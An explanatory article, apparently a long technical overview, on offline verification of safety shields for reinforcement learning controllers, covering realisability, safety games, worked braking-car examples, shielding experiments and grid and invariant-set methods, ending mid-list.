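# Offline verification of safety requirements for a reinforcement learning controller before online deployment

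## Why a safety shield is checked before the controller runs

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many episodes, a learning algorithm adjusts the controller's behaviour so that it collects more reward. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that maps each observation to a proposed action. In robotics, the policy is usually a neural network that takes sensor readings as input and outputs motor commands, such as a speed and a turning rate.

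Well-trained policies still make mistakes. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot to cross unfamiliar rooms with a laser range-finder and no map. The trained policy reached its goal in 98.1% of trials but hit something in 1.2% of episodes, which is too often for a machine that works near people.

A *shield* is a component outside the policy that guards against such mistakes. It enforces a *requirement*: a precise statement, usually in temporal logic (a formal language for describing sequences of events), of what the controlled system must always or never do. With a shield in place, the same cycle repeats at every time step. The controller observes, the policy proposes an action, the shield checks the proposal and replaces it if it would break the requirement, and the robot acts. This cycle is the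 *online loop*. The *offline phase* is all the work that engineers do before the controller acts in its environment. (It has nothing to do with "offline reinforcement learning", which means training from a fixed dataset.)

A shield can replace an unsafe action only if a safe one exists. Requirements that seem sensible individually can together rule out every action in some situation, leaving the shield with no safe replacement. The main purpose of the offline phase is to prove that this cannot happen.

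### Replacing an action or restricting the choice

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put a shield in the loop. A *post-posed* shield sits after the policy and replaces any unsafe action it chooses. A *preemptive* shield sits before the policy and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. For example, if flying north would take a delivery drone into a building, a preemptive shield would leave "north" off the list, while a post-posed shield might change "north" to "west" after the policy chose it.

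The choice between a post-posed and a preemptive shield is mostly practical. A post-posed shield works with an already trained policy, which needs no information about the shield. A preemptive shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, though several common algorithms have versions that do, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*. Replacing actions late can also reduce performance. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) points out that an agent trained under a shield finds a near-optimal strategy within the shield's limits, whereas a shield added after training may have to correct the actions of a strategy that was unsafe all along. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that a shield that intervenes only at the last moment can leave the system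 oscillating at the edge of the safe region.

When every action is unsafe, neither placement helps, because the preemptive shield's list is empty and the post-posed shield has no safe replacement to offer. Alshiekh and colleagues' definition of a correct shield therefore requires that at least one action be available at every step.

### A robot in a dead end

A simplified version of the robot in Kim and colleagues shows how the actions can run out. Suppose the robot has four actions: turn left, turn right, advance and stand still. Its sensors report whether an obstacle is close on the left, on the right and ahead. The designer writes four rules:

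- If an obstacle is close on the left, do not turn left.
- If an obstacle is close on the right, do not turn right.
- If an obstacle is close ahead, do not advance.
- Never stand still.

The rules for the simulated robot are similar but numerical. They prohibit a right turn whenever any laser reading falls below a threshold. The designers computed this threshold in advance from the area that the robot's body sweeps in its largest turn. The rules also limit how far the robot can move forward based on the distance to the obstacle in front. In place of "never stand still", they prohibit the robot from repeating a recent action in the same position, because a robot that only avoids collisions may go back and forth forever.

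Each of the four rules forbids at most one action, so any three of them leave at least one action allowed. But when the robot enters a narrow dead end, with obstacles on the left, on the right and ahead, the four rules together forbid all four actions. The policy proposes "advance", and the shield rejects it but has no allowed action to replace it with. *Unsynthesizable Cores* (2014), a paper on robot specifications, uses the word *deadlock* for a state in which no move meets the safety requirements.

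Deadlock, where a shield has no safe set of actions to offer, can be common. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) tested shields for three agents on a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles. The agents could not communicate, each saw only the cells next to it, and each moved at random among the actions its shield allowed. The shields prevented every collision, but 41.4% of runs ended in deadlock. Letting the agents see two cells away cut that figure to 2.2%. A more conservative shield never deadlocked, but it mostly kept the agents where they were, and with the shorter view all three reached their targets in only 0.6% of runs.

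A shield may also allow an action that leaves it with no permitted action at the next step, which a check of the current step alone would miss. In an example from *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025), a robot with a limited field of view moves to the right, which its shield allows. The move brings an obstacle into view, and the shield for the new position permits no action.

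### Satisfiable and realisable

Two terms from logic separate the rules that can fail in this way from the rules that cannot. Write φ(o, a) for the statement "action a meets all the requirements when the observation is o". The requirements are *satisfiable* if

∃o ∃a φ(o, a),

that is, if there is some observation and some action that together meet them. They are *realisable* if

∀o ∃a φ(o, a),

that is, if for every observation there is an action that meets them.

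The four rules are satisfiable, since a robot on an open floor can advance, but they are not realisable, because a robot at a dead end has no allowed action. The other seven combinations of the three yes-or-no sensor readings each leave at least one action. Realisability requires an allowed action for all eight, because the controller cannot choose its observations. A satisfiability test misses the problem because it needs only one combination with an allowed action.

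*Unsynthesizable Cores* illustrates the same difference with a robot that must patrol two areas. If the areas are not connected, the task is unsatisfiable because the robot fails whatever happens. If a door connects them and somebody can close it, the task is satisfiable but unrealisable.

The order of "for every" and "there is" matters too. Swapping them gives the stronger condition ∃a ∀o φ(o, a), which requires one fixed action that is right for every observation. Suppose the designer knows that the robot will work only in rooms where obstacles are never close on both sides at once. The four rules are then realisable, because the robot can turn left when its left side is clear and turn right otherwise. But no single action is right for every observation, because each turn is wrong next to an obstacle on that side, advancing is wrong in front of a wall, and standing still is always wrong.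 A check with the quantifiers swapped would therefore reject this shield, even though the shield can never get stuck.

If the rules are not realisable, then ∃o ∀a ¬φ(o, a) holds, meaning that for some observation, every action breaks the requirements. A failed check can therefore identify a concrete case, here obstacles on the left, on the right and ahead. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) build their explanations on formulas of this shape, and they report that shield specifications are usually unrealisable at first.

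For requirements that extend over time, the quantifiers alternate: for every first observation there is an action such that for every second observation there is an action, and so on. The check then has the form of a game between the controller and the environment. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the controller can keep meeting the requirements forever. For the toy robot, listing the eight observations and four actions is enough to settle the question. The simulated robot of Kim and colleagues has 23 laser beams, each returning a real number, so its observations can't all be listed and the check needs a procedure that handles infinitely many cases at once.

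### Reasons to settle the question offline

An alternative would be to run the shielded robot in simulation for a long time and see whether it ever has no allowed action. Kim and colleagues tried this with several versions of their rule against repeated actions. With one version, this never happened in 500 test episodes, yet the realisability check showed that it was possible. Testing can miss such failures because a shield that fails in one episode out of 200 will still pass a 500-episode test about 8% of the time.

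The check can reject a shield that would never leave the robot stuck, because it covers every value that the sensors and the shield's record of past steps could take, including combinations that may never occur in a real building. If the check fails, the designer can write down an assumption that excludes the impossible cases and run the check again. This takes some effort, but it also documents what the shield relies on.

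Giving the shield a default action for emergencies does not remove the need for a proof. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions braking and landing as fallbacks for a controller that has left the winning region. For a slow indoor robot, stopping is often fine, even if it breaks the rule about standing still. But a car that stops on a level crossing is not safe, and an aeroplane cannot stop in the air. Kim and colleagues point out that complex and changing environments do not always offer a safe default. Where one does exist, its safety depends on what can happen next, so somebody has to establish that it is safe before the robot relies on it.

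A conflict is also easier to fix if it is found offline. A designer who learns of the dead end before deployment can let the robot reverse, relax the rule about standing still, add a sensor, or keep the robot out of narrow corridors. If the conflict first appears while the controller is running, the robot is already in the corridor and the shield has only a fraction of a second to respond.

Finally, engineers can retrain or replace the network without repeating the proof, because the formula ∀o ∃a φ(o, a) means that an allowed action always exists and does not involve the policy. They do have to repeat the proof if they change the requirements or alter what the robot's actions do, for instance by fitting a faster motor.

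### Safer training and verification of the network

One alternative to shielding is to make the policy itself safer during training, by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unsafe event or by limiting the average amount of unsafe behaviour. These methods reduce accidents, but they work on expected values. Suppose a short cut earns 1 extra point, a crash loses 100, and the short cut leads to a crash once in 200 attempts. The average gain is 1 − 100/200 = 0.5, so a policy that maximises reward will take the short cut and sometimes crash. A larger penalty would change this calculation, but the policy still learns from a finite number of episodes and may never have encountered the situation in which it fails. In the experiments of Yang and Yoshida, a penalty made collisions fall faster during training but did not eliminate them, while every shielded policy had none.

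The other approach is to verify the network. A verifier checks whether any input in a given range makes a trained network produce a forbidden output. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) did this for a simple navigation task in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained more than 250 policies and picked the five best, none of which collided in 100 random trials. The verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. In a separate measurement, again without a shield, the same policies had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%.

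Verification is thus far more thorough than testing, but it takes a lot of computation. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly as networks grow. The networks in this task had only two hidden layers of 16 units, yet mapping the inputs on which each one was provably safe took about two hours per network on a computing cluster. Generating the shield took 2.69 seconds. These times are for different tasks, and a shield for harder requirements can take much longer to generate, but that time does not depend on the size of the network. Corsi and colleagues analysed hundreds of policies with near-perfect test results and found none that was safe on every input. A verifier can find the inputs where a policy fails but does not supply a better action for them, whereas a shield does, provided that its requirements are realisable.

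### What the guarantee says

The offline phase guarantees that the shielded system never violates the requirements, whatever policy it runs, provided that the model of the robot and its surroundings is correct, the stated assumptions hold, and the requirements are realisable under those assumptions. The guarantee holds because at each observation an allowed action exists, the shield either passes the policy's action if it is allowed or substitutes one that is, and the next state is again one from which the controller can continue.

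A shield's safety guarantee is conditional. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shield can keep the system out of every state that its model marks as a collision, but it cannot make a vision system classify an object correctly. In the version of the guarantee that Alshiekh and colleagues prove, the shielded system can break its requirement only after the environment has done something that the model ruled out.

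## Realisability as a game, and the first shields for learning agents (to 2018)

The question of whether a controller can always find an allowed action is older than reinforcement learning. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church posed it for circuits. He asked for a method that takes a logical description of how a circuit's outputs should relate to its inputs, and either builds a circuit that satisfies it or shows that none exists. The inputs never end, and the circuit has to choose each output from the inputs it has received so far.

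Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* illustrates the problem with an arbiter, a circuit that shares a communication bus between two clients. The arbiter must eventually grant every request from a client, but must never grant the bus to both clients at once. One correct solution ignores the requests and grants the bus to each client in turn. It is correct because Church's problem requires only that the circuit satisfy its description.

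Robert McNaughton was the first to observe that Church's problem is equivalent to a game, according to *The Church Problem for Countable Ordinals* (2008). In each round the environment picks an input and the system answers with an output. The system wins if the resulting infinite sequence satisfies the description. A winning strategy is a rule for answering that succeeds against every sequence of inputs, so the description is realisable exactly when the system has one. In 1969 Büchi and Landweber solved the problem in this form. They showed how to compute which player wins, and that the winner needs only finite memory, so a finite circuit can carry out the strategy.

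The solution was far too slow to use. Church's descriptions were formulas in a logic that quantifies over points in time and sets of those points. The method first translates the formula into an automaton (a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence one step at a time), and the translation's running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Finkbeiner quotes Larry Stockmeyer, who in his 1974 thesis called any search for an efficient algorithm "foredoomed".

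### Temporal logic and the hostile environment

A more economical language arrived in 1977, when Amir Pnueli proposed *linear temporal logic* (LTL) for describing what programs do over time. An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of steps, and at each step some basic statements are true and others false. Two operators do most of the work in shielding:

- **G** p ("always p") holds if p is true at the current step and at every later one.
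- **X** p ("next p") holds if p is true at the following step.

The formula G(r ∨ X g), for example, requires that at every step, r is true at that step or g is true at the next. LTL also has operators for "eventually" and "until".

Early attempts to build programs from temporal formulas confused realisability with satisfiability. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, recalled that Wolper and Emerson, working around 1981 with different temporal logics, both concluded that a specification is realisable if and only if it is satisfiable. Their programs were acceptable only if the environment cooperated fully. For example, many sequences satisfy the requirement that an output be on now exactly when an input will be on at the next step, but no controller can guarantee it without knowing the next input in advance, which Pnueli calls clairvoyance.

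Pnueli and Rosner (1988), in *A framework for the synthesis of reactive modules*, gave the condition its modern form. A program with input x and output y that satisfies the formula φ exists if and only if

(∀x)(∃y) A φ(x, y)

is valid over all trees of possible futures, where A means "along every branch". The tree rules out clairvoyance, because two futures that have had the same inputs so far lie on the same branch and must have had the same outputs. The condition extends the one-step test ∀o ∃a φ(o, a) to histories of any length.

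In 1989 Pnueli and Rosner also showed that the time needed to decide realisability grows, in the worst case, doubly exponentially with the length of the LTL formula. One exponential comes from translating the formula into an automaton, and the other from making that automaton deterministic, so that each sequence leads to a single state. For n = 5, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is already about four billion. Finkbeiner notes that the problem is complete for doubly exponential time, so no general algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. According to Pnueli, the result discouraged research on synthesis for a long time.

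### Safety properties

Shields avoid much of this difficulty by enforcing only *safety properties*. A requirement is a safety property if every infinite sequence that violates it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy the requirement. "The car never hits the wall" is a safety property because a crash happens at a definite step. So is "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds", which also depends on the recent past. "Every request eventually receives a grant" is not a safety property, because the grant could still come after any finite wait. Adding a deadline, such as "within ten steps", makes it one.

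Alechina and Logan, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, give a simple way to stay within this class. A formula expresses a safety property if it uses only "and", "or", "always" and "next", with negation applied only to basic statements. Each such formula has a deterministic *safety automaton*, which follows the sequence step by step and stays in its safe states as long as the sequence obeys the formula. The automaton's size can still be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but the formulas that designers want to enforce are often short. Staying within this class makes the game itself easier to solve.

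### Solving the safety game

A safety game has a finite set of states, some of them marked as violations, and a rule δ that gives the next state. In state s, the environment picks an input x, the controller then picks an action a, and the game moves to δ(s, x, a). The controller wins if the game never reaches a violation.

If the controller must choose its action before the environment moves, the stronger condition ∃a ∀o φ(o, a) applies. The drone in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* faces this condition because the wind acts after the drone has chosen a direction. In one cell of the map, the wind can blow the drone into the same building whether it flies north or east, so the paper classes the cell as dangerous even though the drone has not hit anything.

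The algorithm for finding the winning region works by deletion. It starts with W₀, the set of all states that are not violations. In each round it keeps only the states from which the controller can answer every input with a move into the current set:

Wᵢ₊₁ = { s in Wᵢ : for every input x there is an action a with δ(s, x, a) in Wᵢ }

The algorithm deletes a state if some input leaves the controller with no action that leads into the remaining set. Deleting one state may leave another without such an action, so the algorithm repeats the test until a round deletes nothing. The set that remains is the winning region, and the requirement is realisable if the initial state is in it.

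The controller can stay in the remaining set forever, because for every state in the set and every input, some action leads back into the set. From a deleted state, the environment can force a violation. A state deleted in round 1 has an input after which every action leads immediately to a violation. A state deleted in a later round has an input after which every action leads either to a violation or to a state deleted in an earlier round. The round in which a state is deleted is therefore the greatest number of steps for which the controller can delay the violation.

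Each round except the last deletes at least one state, so the algorithm must stop. With suitable bookkeeping, its running time is linear in the size of the game. Pnueli credits Ramadge and Wonham with the 1989 linear-time result for requirements of the form "always p", which came in the same year as the discouraging result for LTL in general.

### A car braking towards a wall

Suppose a car drives straight towards a wall. Its state is its distance d from the wall and its speed v, both whole numbers. At each step the controller lowers the speed by 1, keeps it or raises it by 1, but never takes it below 0. The distance then shrinks by the new speed. The requirement is G(d ≥ 0), so the car may stop at the wall (d = 0) but must not go further.

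Let the speed run from 0 to 4 and the distance from 0 to 10, which gives 55 states without a violation. The environment has no choices here, so the algorithm keeps a state if at least one action leads into the remaining set. Braking is always the best action because it leaves the car slower and further from the wall. The table gives the smallest distance in the final set for each speed.

| Speed v | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
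|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Round 1 deletes the states from which the car cannot avoid crashing on the next step. At speed 4 the car can slow only to 3, so it needs a distance of at least 3, and the algorithm deletes distances 0, 1 and 2. Across all speeds, this round removes six states. Round 2 removes three more. One of them is d = 4, v = 4, because even braking leads to d = 1, v = 3, which is not a crash but was deleted in round 1. Round 3 removes only d = 5, v = 4. Round 4 removes nothing, and 45 states remain.

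The result agrees with a direct calculation. A car that brakes from speed v covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 before it stops, so the winning region consists of the states with

d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

At v = 4 the car needs a distance of 6 to stop. From d = 6 it brakes through distances 3, 1 and 0 and stops at the wall. From d = 5 it reaches distance 2 and then 0, where it is still moving at speed 2, and the third step takes it into the wall. The state d = 5, v = 4 is therefore already a losing state, even though the car has not yet hit the wall.

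A shield for the car checks the winning region at every step. At d = 9, v = 3, it rejects the policy's proposal to accelerate, which would lead to d = 5, v = 4, but allows the other two actions. A check that looked only for an immediate collision would also allow accelerating, because the crash is still three steps away. At d = 10, v = 3, the shield allows all three actions, since accelerating leads to d = 6, v = 4. At d = 6, v = 4, it allows only braking.

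The same method works when the environment also has a move. Suppose the road may be slippery, so that in any step in which the car moves, the environment can carry it one unit further. The controller must now handle both slippery and dry steps. Stopping from speed 4 takes up to 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 units instead of 6, so the requirement is unrealisable for a car that starts at d = 6, v = 4. The algorithm treats a road that is slippery at every step the same as one that is slippery once a year, because it considers only which moves the environment can make, not how often it makes them.

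### The first shields protected hardware

For decades the main goal of synthesis was to generate a complete system from a complete specification. But a full specification can be as hard to write as the design itself, and a chip design may be too complex to verify. The critical properties are often few and simple, so *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed generating a separate component, called a shield, from those properties alone and attaching it to the design's outputs. The shield must ensure *correctness*, meaning that the combined system always satisfies the properties, and *minimum interference*, meaning that the shield changes an output only when it has to, and as little as possible.

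Their running example is a traffic light at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. A lookup table can enforce the first two rules, but the third depends on the last output, which the safety automaton keeps track of. These requirements are realisable because red for both roads is always allowed.

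A shield that must minimise interference is harder to construct than one that only has to win the safety game. After correcting an output, the shield has no record of which allowed output the design should have given. Bloem and colleagues therefore tracked all the possibilities and used later outputs to narrow them down. They also let the shield deviate for at most k consecutive steps after a violation. If the design makes a second mistake during this recovery period, the shield still enforces the properties but no longer minimises its deviations.

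Realisability does not guarantee that a shield can meet the limit k. In one of their examples, two outputs must follow one of two patterns forever. If the design's first output fits neither pattern, the shield has to commit to one. If the design then follows the other, the shield has to deviate from the design's output at every step because of that single mistake.

In a test with two bugs planted in a traffic-light controller, the shield corrected both, each with a change lasting one step, and took a fraction of a second to build. Shields for the bus arbiter of a commercial chip standard were harder to build. Bloem and colleagues tried nine combinations of its properties. Six took between 0.1 and 242 seconds, and the other three had not finished after an hour. One of these three had an automaton with only 12 states, but tracking every possible intention takes time exponential in the number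 of states, and the numbers of inputs and outputs also add to the work. Bloem and colleagues say that critical properties are usually simpler than the ones in this stress test.

### From circuits to learning agents

Alshiekh, Bloem and their colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Unlike a chip design, a learning agent has no intended behaviour for the shield to reconstruct, so the shield continues from the action the agent actually took. This removes the most demanding part of the earlier construction. But a physical environment has dynamics that a traffic light lacks, so the shield needs some model of how cars move to determine when a car must start braking.

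Alshiekh and colleagues call this model an *abstraction*. They assume the environment is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which the current state and action determine the probability of each next state. A function maps each state to a label that keeps only what matters for safety. The abstraction is a safety automaton that reads these labels and the actions, and it contains no probabilities or rewards. It must accept every sequence the real environment can produce. It may also accept sequences that never occur, which makes the shield more cautious but not less safe.

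Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes an inlet valve and tries to save energy, without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out at all times. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. In LTL the rule for closing the valve is

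G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

and the rule for opening it is the same with the two words exchanged.

The construction of the shield has three steps.

1. Combine the automaton for the requirement with the abstraction into one safety game. A state of the game records the position of both automata, and for the tank there are 602 such states.
2. Compute the winning region.
3. For each state and label, list the actions that lead back into the winning region. Preemptive and post-posed shields both work from this list.

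The resulting shield enforces two thresholds that do not appear in the requirements. It prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the three-second rule means an opened valve may add 2 litres per second for three seconds while nothing flows out. Starting from 93 litres, this raises the level to 99, the highest level that stays below 100. Similarly, the tank may lose 3 litres before a closed valve can open again, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

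Alshiekh and colleagues base their proof of correctness on the winning region. In each of its states, for every label that can come next, some action leads to another winning state.

They also proved that the shield forbids no more than it must. If it forbids an action, then in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, that action leads to a violation with positive probability whatever the agent does afterwards. The real environment may be more benign, but the shield has no information to distinguish the two. How permissive the shield is therefore depends on how precise the abstraction is.

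The last theoretical result is that any learning algorithm that converges to an optimal policy on Markov decision processes still converges with the shield in place, because the shield and the environment together form another such process. This holds only if the agent can observe the shield's state and the shield's rule for choosing replacement actions stays fixed.

If the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the game counts this as a win for the controller, which Alechina and Logan call a "debatable choice". The choice makes sense for synthesis, since otherwise an impossible event could make a sound requirement unrealisable. But it also means that once the model has proved wrong, the shield may allow any action.

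### The experiments of 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated settings. Each shield whose build time they report took 2 seconds or less to build on a desktop computer.

The first experiments used two grid worlds in which a robot had to visit coloured regions in order while avoiding walls. It also could not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps on the 9 by 9 grid, and had to avoid a moving opponent on the 15 by 9 grid. Only the unshielded robots ever received penalties for violations, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. An unshielded robot with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward on the smaller grid.

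Part of the speed came from a refinement of the post-posed shield. The robot ranked up to three actions instead of submitting just one, and the shield executed the highest-ranked safe action. Each step could then give the robot information on up to four actions. On the larger grid, the robot found the optimal path only when it submitted three actions and received no penalty when the shield overrode it.

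In the second setting, a car learned to drive clockwise around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. The shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank setting, all agents found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it significantly faster.

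The fourth setting was the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine collects divers. The shield forced the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without divers. The shield prevented all violations of these rules and left the score about the same.

The absence of violations is expected from the proof, so these experiments mostly add information about learning speed, which Alshiekh and colleagues present as reward curves. The settings also favoured the method. The abstractions of the grid worlds were exact. In *Seaquest*, the agent had only the screen images, but the shield read the oxygen level, depth and number of divers directly from the simulator, which a robot in a real building would not have.

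### Why the method needs finitely many states and actions

*Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025) points out that research on Church's problem narrowed to finite-state systems after Büchi and Landweber. The shields of 2015 and 2017 inherited this restriction, and the deletion algorithm relies on it twice.

First, each round tests the inputs and actions of every state, which cannot be done one by one if speed and distance are real numbers. Second, the algorithm is guaranteed to stop only because a finite set cannot keep losing states forever. In the braking car example, the last deletion at speed v happens in round v − 1. Without upper limits on speed and distance, every round would therefore delete states and the algorithm would run forever, even with whole numbers and even though a short formula, d ≥ v(v − 1)/2, describes the answer.

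One way to avoid the problem is to use a finite abstraction of the infinite environment, such as the 60-pixel rule for the simulated car. But someone has to find an abstraction that covers everything the environment can do and is still precise enough for the requirement to be realisable. Simply rounding the sensor readings soon produces too many cases. Rounding each of the 23 laser readings on Kim and colleagues' robot to one of ten levels would give 10²³ possible observations. A computer checking a billion of them per second would need about three million years to check them all once.

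### Current tools for finite models

Where a finite model is available, building a shield has become much easier. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present TempestPy, a Python library that connects their shield generator, Tempest, to the standard programming interface for reinforcement learning environments. Previously, users had to extract the shield from Tempest's output and write their own code to attach it to the agent.

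In the offline phase, the user supplies a safety property and a model of the environment written in PRISM, a language for probabilistic systems. TempestPy then computes the risk of every action in every state, which is the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the controller takes that action and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows the actions whose risk does not exceed a threshold. With a threshold of zero and an environment modelled as an adversary, this gives the same kind of absolute guarantee as the safety game; higher thresholds allow some risk. In the online loop, a short user-written function translates each observation into a model state, and the library either masks the forbidden actions or replaces them.

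TempestPy still builds a shield when the requirement is unrealisable. In a state where no action meets the threshold, its preemptive shield allows the least risky actions. The agent therefore always has an action available, but a designer who wants a guarantee has to check that the initial state has an action within the threshold.

Pranger and Könighofer also provide a set of grid worlds, MiniGridSafe, for which the software writes the PRISM model automatically. In one, an agent has to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. They trained agents with a zero-risk shield and without a shield, and averaged results over five runs. The shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the adversary. The unshielded agents never learned to avoid it, and the number of times it caught them rose steadily throughout training.

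For other environments, users still have to write the model themselves, which can take considerable effort and expertise. Tempest is also restricted to small state spaces because it stores each state of its model individually, although *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions shielding methods that handle billions of states. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic methods, which represent whole sets of states at once.

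## Continuous states: grids, invariant sets and certified fallbacks (2018 to 2023)

Suppose the braking car keeps its three actions but can now have any real speed and any distance from the wall. The deletion algorithm tests states one by one, so it would never finish its first round.

Rounding every measurement down to a whole number gives a finite list but is not safe. A car at d = 1.5, v = 2.5 rounds to d = 1, v = 2, which is in the winning region because a car at speed 2 needs only 1 unit to stop. The real car brakes to speeds 1.5, 0.5 and 0, so it needs 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 units to stop and hits the wall.

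Researchers have found four ways around the problem, which differ in how much they prove offline and how much they leave to the online loop.

### Grids

The most direct solution is to divide the state space into a grid and treat each cell as a single state. The grid has finitely many cells, so the deletion algorithm works again. Because the algorithm doesn't track where in a cell the system is, it keeps a cell only if some action leads from every point in the cell to cells that are still in the set.

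In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt and colleagues set this up as a game. The controller chooses an action for the current cell, and its opponent then chooses any cell reachable from some point in the current cell with that action. They prove that a strategy that wins on the grid also keeps the continuous system safe. The algorithm produces a table of the allowed actions in each cell offline, so the shield only has to find the current cell and look up its allowed actions online.

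Assuming the worst point makes the shield more cautious. The car at d = 2.3, v = 2.5 needs 2 units to stop, so it can stop 0.3 units from the wall. On a grid of unit cells, it shares a cell with every state whose distance and speed are both at least 2 and less than 3. That cell includes d = 2, v = 2.9, where the car needs 1.9 + 0.9 = 2.8 units to stop and crashes. The algorithm has to delete the whole cell, so the shield also treats the state d = 2.3, v = 2.5 as unsafe.

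Cells with sides of 0.1 are small enough in this case. The car's cell then contains distances from 2.3 to 2.4 and speeds from 2.5 to 2.6, and no car in it needs more than 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 units to stop. But the grid now has 100 times as many cells, and with four state variables instead of two it would have 10,000 times as many. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) eases this somewhat by letting the user set the cell size separately for each variable.

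The safety proof holds only if the game includes every transition the real system can make. These transitions are easy to work out for the car, but Brorholt and colleagues study *hybrid systems*, which combine differential equations with sudden changes. Their running example is a ball that a player must keep bouncing. The player can act every 0.1 seconds but can hit the ball only when it is at least 4 metres up, and each bounce off the ground reduces its speed by a random 3% to 15%. Working out which cells the ball can reach from a given cell means deciding whether a formula over the real numbers is true, which may take doubly exponential time. If the equations contain trigonometric functions, the problem becomes undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

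Brorholt and colleagues therefore sampled the transitions instead of proving them. Their program places evenly spaced points in each cell, simulates one time period from each point and records the cells in which the simulations end. It can miss a transition that starts between two points, so the resulting shield has no hard guarantee of safety.

They tested the shields for a million episodes with an agent that acted at random. On the coarser of two grids for the ball, they found an unsafe run when the program had used two sample points per dimension, but none with four or more. They also found none for a car-following controller, a voltage converter and an oil pump. For these three systems, they put the probability of a safe run at 99.9995% or more, with 99% confidence, so the tests cannot rule out a failure rate of one run in 200,000.

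Another problem with sampling is that the result can depend on the number of sample points. For the voltage converter on the coarsest grid, the program found a safe strategy with two points per dimension but classed the initial state as unsafe with three or four. It found that strategy only because the sampled game lacked some real transitions. On finer grids, it found a safe strategy every time.

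Proving the transitions is possible but slow. Brorholt and colleagues also tried JuliaReach, a program that computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach. For the ball on a grid of 3.6 million cells, this took 41 hours, while sampling four points per dimension took 19 minutes. On a grid with a quarter as many cells, JuliaReach could not prove that a safe strategy exists, probably because its sets were too large.

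### Controlled invariant sets

A formula can describe infinitely many states without dividing them into cells. In control theory, a *controlled invariant set* is a set C of safe states with the following property:

for every state x in C there is an action u such that f(x, u, w) is in C for every disturbance w.

Here f gives the next state, and a disturbance is anything the controller cannot choose, such as a gust of wind. The winning region is the largest set with this property. The deletion algorithm approaches this region from the outside, so its set may contain losing states until it finishes. A controlled invariant set lies inside the winning region and is safe to use even if it is much smaller. Finding one that contains the initial state proves that the requirement is realisable, but failing to find one does not prove that it is unrealisable.

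For the car with real speeds, a short formula describes the set. Let n be the whole part of v, so that n = 2 for v = 2.5. Full braking takes the car through the speeds v − 1, v − 2, …, v − n and then to 0, so the distance it needs is

D(v) = nv − n(n + 1)/2.

At v = 2.5 this gives 5 − 3 = 2. Let C be the set of all states with d ≥ D(v). Full braking never leaves C:

- If v is less than 1, braking stops the car at once. Its distance stays the same and D(0) = 0, so the new state is in C.
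- If v is at least 1, the new speed is v − 1, with whole part n − 1, and the new distance is d − (v − 1). The new stopping distance is (n − 1)(v − 1) − (n − 1)n/2, which equals D(v) − (v − 1). Braking has reduced the distance and the stopping distance by the same amount, so the first is still at least as large as the second.

D(v) is a sum of nonnegative speeds, so C contains no state beyond the wall. From any state outside C, even full braking ends in a crash, so C is the whole winning region. The proof requires no upper limit on speed.

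The earlier formula for whole numbers, d ≥ v(v − 1)/2, does not work for fractional speeds. At v = 2.5 it requires only 1.875 units. A car at d = 1.9 would pass this test, brake to v = 1.5 at d = 0.4, and hit the wall at the next step.

Most systems are too complicated for anyone to derive the set by hand. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) search for one automatically after training a neural network to control the system. They look for a much simpler program that imitates the network, and prove that this program is safe instead of analysing the network itself. For a pendulum balanced upright, with angle η and angular velocity ω, the program set the control action to −12.05η − 5.87ω.

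The proof uses a polynomial E that separates the states the program can reach from the unsafe ones. It has to meet three conditions:

1. E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
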